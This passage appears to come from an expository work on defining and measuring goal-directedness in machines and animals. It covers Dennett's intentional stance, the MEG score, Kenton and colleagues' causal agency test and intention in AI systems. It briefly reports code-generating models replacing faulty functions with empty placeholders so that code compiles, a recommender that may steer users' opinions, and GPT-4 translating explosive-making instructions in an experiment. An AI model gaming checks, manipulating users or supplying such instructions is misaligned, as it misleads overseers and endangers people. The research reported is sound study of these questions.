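Dennett's remark that creatures only have to behave as if they had asked themselves a question reflects a theory he had held since *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971). The paper defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. ("Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, and does not mean "deliberate".) The definition sets no conditions on how a system works or who made it. It covers the man who searches his house for keys he left in the car, since his desire for the keys and his false belief about where they are predict where he will look.

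### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example is a player who wants to predict a chess computer's next move. The player can do this in three ways, which Dennett calls stances:

- From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work for every move in principle, but it involves far too many variables. In practice people use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will not answer.
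- From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part does its job. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.
- From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the design is also good. He works out the most rational move, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make it. This fails if the machine plays badly, if he misjudges what information it has, or if several moves are equally good.

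The intentional stance can predict behavior that a law about bodily movements would get wrong. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to respond to a signal by taking exactly four steps and pressing a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. A law linking the signal to those movements would predict that the mouse takes four steps and jabs its nose into the air. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants food and expects to get it by pressing the bar would predict a fifth step. The intentional stance predicts the result and leaves the means open, so it is most useful for systems with high plasticity.

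Dennett compares the intentional stance to taking out a loan, because it assumes that the system is intelligent without yet explaining how. A developer who says that a replanning pipeline wants the tests to pass may predict its behavior well, but still has to explain how it finds the faults.

### What a thermostat believes

In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical matter, and he did not mind whether people called the computer's states beliefs or "belief-analogues". In *True Believers* (1981), he made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

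The intentional stance seems to give every object goals, but Dennett excludes objects whose behaviour it doesn't help us predict. He imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If we assume the lectern is rational, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that, and Dennett had made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

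A thermostat does slightly better. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), granted it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. The philosopher John Searle objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that gives thermostats beliefs is false. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, and that nobody looks for such qualities in a thermostat.

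Dennett granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he agreed that this was too generous. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if an engineer attached it to a different sensor and output. Strictly, it believes only that some quantity is too high or too low and that a certain action will correct it.

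Dennett then imagines improving the device. An eye lets it recognise shivering people, an ear lets people tell it how cold they are, and some knowledge of geography lets it conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. With each addition it becomes harder to use the device for anything but keeping a room warm. Eventually nobody can imagine another setting in which it would work, and Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and about this room.

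For Dennett, the thermostat and the person differ in how many connections they have to the world. Searle could reply that extra connections only add to the beliefs that people pretend a machine has. A measure of goal-directedness can largely avoid this dispute about the nature of belief, because one can ask how well an assumed goal predicts a machine's behaviour without deciding whether the machine really wants anything.

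*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter requirement, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. Probably no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, so "it wants food" unifies them in a way that the chemistry does not. A basic thermostat should fail this condition, since one switch explains everything it does, but Dennett's improved version might pass.

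### Patterns that a physicist could miss

If the intentional stance is only a shortcut, then whether something has goals might depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat.

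Dennett answers with a prediction contest. A Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss for dinner. She asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every junction and near miss on the route, and cannot see how the human did it. The Martian misses a pattern that would have survived many changes of detail, such as a different route or shop. Dennett concludes that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but "the facts about the success or failure of the stance" are objective.

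Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defines a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete record, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a picture of 1,000 dots shows black and white bars, with 20 stray dots of the wrong colour. Recording every dot takes 1,000 bits. Describing the bars might take 50 bits and locating each stray dot about ten, for a total of 250. Two people could choose different patterns in the same picture, one simpler but with more exceptions, and both patterns would be real.

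### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, apart from occasional slips, while an agent chooses the actions that best serve some goal, again with slips. If *D* is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices considered, and *G* is the same for all the agents, and both explanations start out equally likely, then Bayes' rule gives

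probability of being an agent = *G*/(*D* + *G*).

A stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because its curved fall is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is better described as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than the vast list of numbers needed to state its rules. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

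The experiments took place in a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10^14 different devices. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. The researchers made an object follow various paths and calculated how surprising each path would be if the object were a device and if it were an agent. The figures are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

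| Path | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The fifth path counts as an agent's only because the calculation allows for rare changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent's figure would rise to 92.1, above the device's, and the path would count as a device's.

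These results measure how strong the evidence is, not how goal-directed the object is. The straight path to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by a factor of more than 900. The wasteful path to the blue balloon favours it by a factor of nearly 100,000, mainly because the longer path contains more evidence. The comparison also allows only two answers, agent or device, so it gives the random walker a 92% probability of being a device even though neither answer fits.

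The result for the wall-follower depends on the list of goals. One could say it wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four, so the agent explanation could not include it. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective for a related reason: it reflects what the observer knew and assumed at the start.

### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the two-way choice with a score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an assumed goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. The calculation has four steps:

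1. The modeller picks the decisions to examine, the options at each one, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how well it serves the assumed goal.
2. For each level of success, from the worst possible to the best, the modeller finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. Such behaviour assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(*βu*), where *u* is the option's expected utility. When *β* is zero, all options are equally likely, and as *β* grows, the best option takes over.
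3. The modeller chooses the *β* that best predicts what the system actually does, and averages the logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's choices.
4. The modeller subtracts the same average for random guessing, which is ln(1/*n*) when there are *n* options.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally often. It moves left or right, and the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires e^(2*β*) = 4, so *β* = ln 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average is 0 and it scores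 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score. The first is that it lies between zero and the sum of ln *n* over all decisions. Random choice scores zero, and a system scores the maximum if it follows the single best course of action or the single worst one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to happen by accident. A thermostat with reversed wiring would also score as high as a correctly wired one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases, but leave it out for simplicity.

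Second, multiplying the utilities by any number except zero, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the result. A simpler method that always used *β* = 1 would lack this property. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, that method's average would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with ±2, so doubling the utilities would make the same mouse seem more goal-directed.

Third, a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If every course of action has the same expected utility, the most random behaviour with that utility is to choose each action with equal probability, so the assumed goal predicts the system's actions no better than chance.

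When the goal is unknown, the modeller can still use this method by trying many utility functions and keeping the highest score. A related theorem shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a week.

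### The thermostat reaches the ceiling

A perfect on-off thermostat scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always finds the cheese. The thermostat makes one decision with two options, and for each temperature reading only one option moves the room towards the setpoint. If the utility is +1 for that option and −1 for the other, the thermostat's choice is perfectly predictable, so its score is ln 2.

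Differences in degree must therefore come from the number of decisions and options. A pipeline that always picks the only correct edit out of 1,000 scores ln 1,000, or 6.9, for each choice, about as much as ten decisions by the thermostat. But scores add up over time, so a thermostat that takes a reading every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day and scores about 99.8, slightly more than a pipeline that makes 14 such choices (96.7).

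Dividing each total by its maximum doesn't solve the problem, because every perfect system then scores 1. Averaging per decision puts the pipeline far ahead of the thermostat, which is closer to most people's intuition. But that average depends on how finely the modeller divides the options, just as plasticity depended on how an observer counts means.

### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than intended. The top right corner is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The researchers scored each program twice, once for this known reward and once for the best-fitting goal that a small neural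 network could find.

In the first experiment, the program made a random move with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 at each step. The scores fell as this probability increased. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the score for the known reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the best-fitting goal fell from 26.1 to 2.9. The gap between the two scores is probably due to the kind of mistakes the program made. In MEG's model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, but the program was just as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else.

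In the second experiment, the program behaved optimally while the researchers enlarged the goal area. The score for the known reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The general fall makes sense, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. If 100 of the pipeline's 1,000 edits had worked equally well, its score for that choice would fall from 6.9 to ln 10, or 2.3. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares.

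With one goal square, the neural network's search scored only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the known reward. A perfect search would have scored at least 37.8 if the network could represent that reward, so this search probably missed the best answer. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method guarantees only a lower bound when the goal is unknown. They ran these experiments on a laptop and do not know how well the method would work on large problems. The method also requires running different policies in the system's surroundings, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

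### What the score depends on

A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables the goal includes. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. This is the lectern problem again, and MEG avoids it by letting the modeller leave the system's own actions out of the goal. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. The score can also mislead if the modeller leaves out a variable that matters. When Sumner's models replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, they would probably have scored well for the goal of producing a program that compiles and badly for the goal of producing one that works.

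The score also depends on the circumstances in which someone measures it. Suppose a thermostat's switch sticks, so that the furnace stays on whatever the reading. If the room is too cold at half the readings and too warm at the other half, the switch scores zero for keeping the room comfortable. If the room is too cold at 80% of the readings, the switch scores 0.19, by the same arithmetic as for the first mouse. In a winter so cold that every reading is too low, it scores 0.69, the same as a working thermostat. Raising the outside temperature would reveal the difference, because the stuck switch would leave the furnace on even when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues make such changes central to their test. Their causal definition can be read as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it.

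MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a system might one day reveal which variables its goals concern. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, and the classifiers' failure on raw weights doesn't rule out other ways of looking inside.

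### Is goal-directedness only in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that behaviour cannot provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Some of their cases are variations on the mouse.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, there is no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that pursues cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This may be true of the informal definition, which asks whether the behaviour fits the assumption that the mouse is optimising. But no choice affects the outcome, so by the third property every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is also the highest score available in that maze and that all behaviours are therefore equally goal-directed. However, a score of zero attributes no goal-directedness to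 any of the mice, so the score is not too permissive here.

The case does expose a different weakness, which is that the score depends on the mouse's circumstances as well as its habits. A mouse that thoroughly searches an empty maze seems to be after something, like the man without his keys, but it scores zero for cheese. If the cheese is there one day in ten and the mouse always goes towards it, its average score over all days is a tenth of 0.69, or 0.07, although it has the same habits as the mouse that scored 0.69. The score therefore measures the amount of evidence in a given set of circumstances.

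In another case a stone takes the mouse's place. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the third property may already deal with this case, but the first does so more directly, because a stone has only one option and ln 1 is zero. A careless modeller could still get a positive score by listing three options for the stone (left, right and staying put). Something determined to miss the cheese would choose at random between staying put and moving away from it, so it would stay put half the time, rather than the third expected by chance. The stone, which always stays put, would then score ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.41 for avoiding cheese. The error is in the model, because the stone never had the other two options.

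Their third case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the mouse's score depends on how one formalises the case. If the goal concerns only where the mouse ends up, both directions have the same utility and the score is zero. The score could be positive only if the modeller treated the two routes into the black hole as different outcomes.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument about which goal a mouse has. Like that of Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, the mouse's behavior fits several goals equally well: getting this cheese, any cheese or any food. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, but there are always further refinements to test. They also point out that the method assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with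 the number of decisions. That is a serious practical problem for a pipeline of many models, but being hard to calculate doesn't make a quantity less objective.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of agency requires an observer to settle four things: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these commitments a reference frame and say the choice of frame is arbitrary. For example, one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

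The need for a frame does not by itself make the answer subjective. A car's speed also depends on a frame, since it is zero relative to the driver, but once someone chooses the road as the frame, everyone can agree on the speed. Goal-directedness would be subjective if we had no reason to prefer one frame to another, but the stuck thermostat and the stone suggest that we often do. A frame that includes warm days distinguishes a working thermostat from a broken one, and a frame that gives the stone three options describes it incorrectly. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames.

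Dennett accepts that two sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person's behavior about equally well, and better than any others anyone could devise. There would then be no fact about which set the person really has, although it would still be an objective fact that both predict well.

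## The causal test: would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as a plug that a plumber chose, so someone who sees only that the water has stopped can't tell which is in the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a bigger plug, but the rock would have been the same size. The rock is therefore not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

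To pass the causal test, a system must change its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, if its actions had other effects. A thermostat changes its action whenever the room gets too warm or too cold, but it follows the same rule all winter.

### The mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues state the test in terms of causal graphs. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, changes the second. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, and it differs from observing the variable. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one.

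In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

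This graph would look the same if the mouse went right for no reason. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of moving as intended, the mechanism for the cheese is the chance that it is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. The test is whether changing either of the first two mechanisms changes the policy.

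Going right succeeds if the mouse moves right and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if the mouse slips left and the cheese is there instead (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). With these probabilities, going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left succeeds 30% of the time.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
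|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 58% | 42% |

If someone moves the cheese, an agent's policy should switch from right to left. It should also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, but not if both changes happen together. The experimenter has to choose the change carefully, as the last row shows. Slightly more slippery ice makes success less likely, but going right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right has not failed the test.

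A mouse can adapt only to changes it can find out about. Suppose it has learned over many trials to go right for cheese, and the experimenter then moves the cheese to the left for a single trial. The mouse goes right and probably misses the cheese, but we can't tell from this whether it is an agent. If the cheese stays on the left for hundreds of trials, the mouse has a chance to learn, so its behavior can reveal whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues count the first change as an intervention on an ordinary variable, made after the mouse has settled on its policy, and the second as an intervention on a mechanism.

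### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

The procedure for discovering agents does not require anyone to know in advance which variables are decisions or what the goals are. It goes roughly like this:

1. The experimenter chooses the variables and works out how to measure and set each one and its mechanism.
2. She takes the variables in pairs. Holding all the others fixed, she sets one member of the pair to different values and draws an arrow if the other changes. For an adaptable mouse, she finds arrows to its policy from the mechanisms of both the ice and the cheese.
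3. She separates goals from means by cutting off a variable's effects. If the mouse's chance of cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, and it learns this, it stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position was therefore only a means. The cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut off, so the mouse's response to the cheese remains.
4. She checks that the policy adapts because of its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer moves it at all, its policy should stop responding to the cheese as well.
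5. She labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every change. Another is that no two agents share a goal. When a robot helps a human pursue the human's goal, this assumption fails, and the procedure wrongly merges the two into one agent. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

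Kenton and colleagues use the method to correct a safety argument. One of those colleagues, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with others that a content recommender should aim for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, their clicks would change, which would change the model and then the recommender's policy. Because the policy adapts to how recommendations influence people, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender may influence people in a goal-directed way.

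### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Suppose a faulty heater cools the room whenever it is on. The thermostat turns it on because the room is too cold, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat's rule does not change, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

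They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. Training adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers often freeze them when training ends. If someone then reverses the effects of the program's actions, it generally carries on as before. Had it been trained with the reversed effects, it would have learned to behave differently. By this test, the training process is an agent, but the trained program generally is not.

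Kenton and colleagues admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This fits evolution well, since an animal born with a fixed taste for one kind of berry won't change its taste when that berry becomes poisonous, but its lineage may evolve a different one. Including the creation process also explains why a thermostat's rule suits a heater, which would look like a coincidence if we considered only the thermostat.

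The drawback of including the maker is that almost anything can then become part of an agent. The plumber would have chosen a different plug for a different pipe, so the plug and the plumber together pass the test, but few people would conclude that the plug has a goal. Philosophers who defined goals by behaviour would also object that the causal account counts neither an accidentally assembled thermostat nor the accident that produced it as an agent, even though that thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees as well as any other.

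### The homeostat with a reversed connection

Ashby's experiments with reversed connections in his homeostat come very close to the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, though they do not discuss the machine. The position of a stepping switch sets how the homeostat responds to its magnet, so the position is the policy. When Ashby reversed a connection, the switch moved to a setting that made the magnet stable again. The policy changed because the output's effects had changed, without anyone rebuilding the machine. The homeostat is therefore an agent even when its maker is left out of the analysis, whereas the thermostat is not.

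The switch also passes the check in the fourth step. If someone disconnects its output from the magnet, reversing the output no longer moves the magnet, so the switch does not respond to the reversal.

The homeostat keeps the first setting that works, even if a better one is available. This violates the proof's assumption of optimal response, so the proof does not guarantee that the procedure would classify the homeostat correctly. But the definition requires only that the policy adapt, and real mice don't respond optimally either.

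A more serious objection is Ashby's own point that the homeostat follows one permanent rule if an observer counts the switches as part of its state. On that view its policy never changes, so it fails the test. But the mouse would fail too, because one could call everything it has learned a state of its brain and say that its way of learning never changes. Kenton and colleagues draw the line with repeated trials, where the mouse's policy can change only between trials. The homeostat roughly fits this, since it holds each setting for a short time before trying another. Its agency is still narrow, because it has only one goal and detects a change in its connections only when a magnet passes its limit.

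### Where the predictive score disagrees

MacDermott and colleagues developed their predictive score, MEG, partly to improve on the causal test. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both methods, so they are partly criticizing their own earlier work. The two methods can give opposite results for the same system.

| System | MEG score | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Rock that fits the pipe, if a modeller lists ten possible sizes and only one fits | 2.30 | Not an agent |
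| Working thermostat, per reading | 0.69 | Not an agent without its makers |
| Mouse that always goes right, whatever happens | 0.69 | Not an agent |
| Mouse that goes to the better side 55% of the time, and switches when the cheese moves | 0.005 | Agent |

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's choices in the observed circumstances. While the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse that always goes right does exactly what a perfect cheese-seeker would do. The causal test shows that this match is accidental. The test is less useful for the mouse that goes to the better side 55% of the time. That mouse moves almost at random, but under the test it is as much an agent as a mouse that always adapts perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this yes-or-no answer fits poorly with Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees.

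They also object that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes a variable a mechanism. A graph of the same mouse and cheese can include mechanism variables or leave them out, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. This choice can matter for a real machine, as the homeostat shows.

Their last complaint is that the procedure is theoretical. The experimenter leaves out each variable or mechanism in turn and sets all the others in every combination. With two possible values each, three ordinary variables and their three mechanisms require up to 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments. Ten variables and their mechanisms require up to 20 × 2¹⁹, or more than ten million. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist but usually require further assumptions.

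MEG has the opposite weakness, because a score may not hold outside the circumstances in which someone calculated it. MacDermott and colleagues call this MEG's primary drawback. Two almost identical policies can even get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG on the results of interventions, but leave this to future work.

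The mouse on ice shows how this might work. Suppose each mouse spends half its trials with the cheese usually on the right and half with it usually on the left, and has time to learn each arrangement. A mouse that always goes right picks the better side half the time, so it scores zero. A mouse that always switches to the better side scores 0.69, and one that picks the better side 80% of the time scores 0.19. Like the causal test, the score is sensitive to change, but it also measures degree. It would still depend on which changes the experimenter made and how often.

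### Which variables, and which agent

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of the causal test depends on which variables the graph includes. Suppose a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because people would have made a different thermometer for a different temperature scale. If she leaves out the readings instead, the goal becomes a particular kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find each answer reasonable in its context.

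The choice of what to include in the causal graph can also change the number of agents the test identifies. Some reinforcement learning programs have a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which chooses an action according to those predictions. The test identifies both as agents, but the actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one, so neither has the reward as its goal. If the graph leaves out the critic, the test identifies a single agent whose goal is the reward.

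Kenton and colleagues considered both graphs accurate but did not prove it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a simple graph as a valid summary of a detailed one if both predict the same results under every intervention that the simple one can represent. The single-agent graph meets this condition.

Anything acts optimally for a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, so even the rock is an agent in a trivial sense. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial agent to also behave differently in at least two sets of circumstances. They prove that parts whose policies never change cannot together form a non-trivial agent, provided that the summary keeps all the information on which the group acts. A thousand ordinary thermostats in a building therefore don't form a non-trivial agent, however well they regulate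 its temperature together. The theorem qualifies the earlier point that a goal-directed whole can emerge from parts that are not agents, since at least one part must have a policy that changes with circumstances.

Jørgensen and colleagues then measure how closely a group resembles one agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much pollution their country should emit. The researchers change some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as a single agent with its own goal. They compare the error of this prediction with the error of predicting no change.

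| Voting system | Error when each country is one agent | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote decides | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A country is easy to predict as one agent if it follows its median voter, but not if it follows a random citizen. A high prediction error may arise because the country doesn't resemble an agent, or because the researchers assumed the wrong form of goal or trained their prediction model badly. Random choice also makes prediction harder, whatever the model assumes.

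### Intention, and what it takes to inform a system

An agent can adapt to many effects of its actions without aiming at all of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines which effects an agent intends. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good for him, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

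More exactly, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative policy would do at least as well as its actual one, were the alternative guaranteed to produce that outcome in the same cases. The mouse that goes right gets cheese 70% of the time. If going left were certain to bring cheese on exactly the occasions when going right would have, it would also succeed 70% of the time, so the mouse intends to get the cheese. Two refinements cover cases in which an agent acts for several reasons at once and cases in which the outcome sometimes happens regardless.

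That definition depends on the agent's beliefs, which an observer usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, based on the definition by Kenton and colleagues, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly more utility. Without the second condition, a mouse that gets its cheese either way might still go right because it has nothing to gain by changing course.

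Ward and colleagues apply this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. One program, trained only on such levels, kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end once it had the coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

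Both the causal test and this version of intention require the system to find out about the change, so if a mouse does not adapt, someone who disputes the result can always say that it needed more trials. Experimenters should therefore decide beforehand how a system will receive the information and how long it will have. A thermostat fails however long it has, but a slow learner may fail after ten trials and pass after a thousand.

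Describing a change to a system in words is quicker, but the description can itself affect how the system acts. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, in which case GPT-4 was like a man who plans to kill his uncle and runs over a pedestrian without realising it is him. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the sentence meant to guarantee that the user knew how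 to make the explosive also changed what GPT-4 was responding to.

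## Does reaching many goals require a world model?

The causal test leaves open what a system must contain to adapt well when the effects of its actions change. One candidate is a world model, a part that predicts the results of possible actions. Builders of behaviour-based robots and builders of planners can both accept that a world model is useful, but they disagree about whether a system with many goals could do without one.

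To show that a world model is necessary, one must show that every system that reaches enough goals has one, however it was built or trained. A list of successful planners can't establish this. To refute the claim, Brooks's side needs only one system that reaches many different goals, some of them many steps away, and contains no information from which an observer could work out what its actions do. Neither Herbert nor Toto is such a system, because Herbert had only one goal and Toto's linked modules amounted to a map.

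The planners' claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a system contains information about what its actions do, and the stronger is that it also consults that information before it acts. A proof of the weaker version doesn't establish the stronger one.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved something weaker than the title. The title's claim, if true, would go a long way towards settling the dispute, and people still read the theorem as proving it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, concludes that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense".

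In their setting, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's entropy. Suppose a regulator keeps a house at 20 degrees by heating it on cold days, cooling it on hot days and doing nothing on mild days. It has exactly one response to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulators always have exactly one response to each state, and they called this mapping from states to responses a model. The word fits this example because someone who saw only the regulator could tell what the weather was.

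The title goes further than this in several ways:

- The theorem covers only the simplest regulators. If a short burst of heating on a mild day also left the house at 20 degrees, a regulator that tossed a coin between heating and doing nothing would be just as good, but its responses would no longer match the weather one to one.
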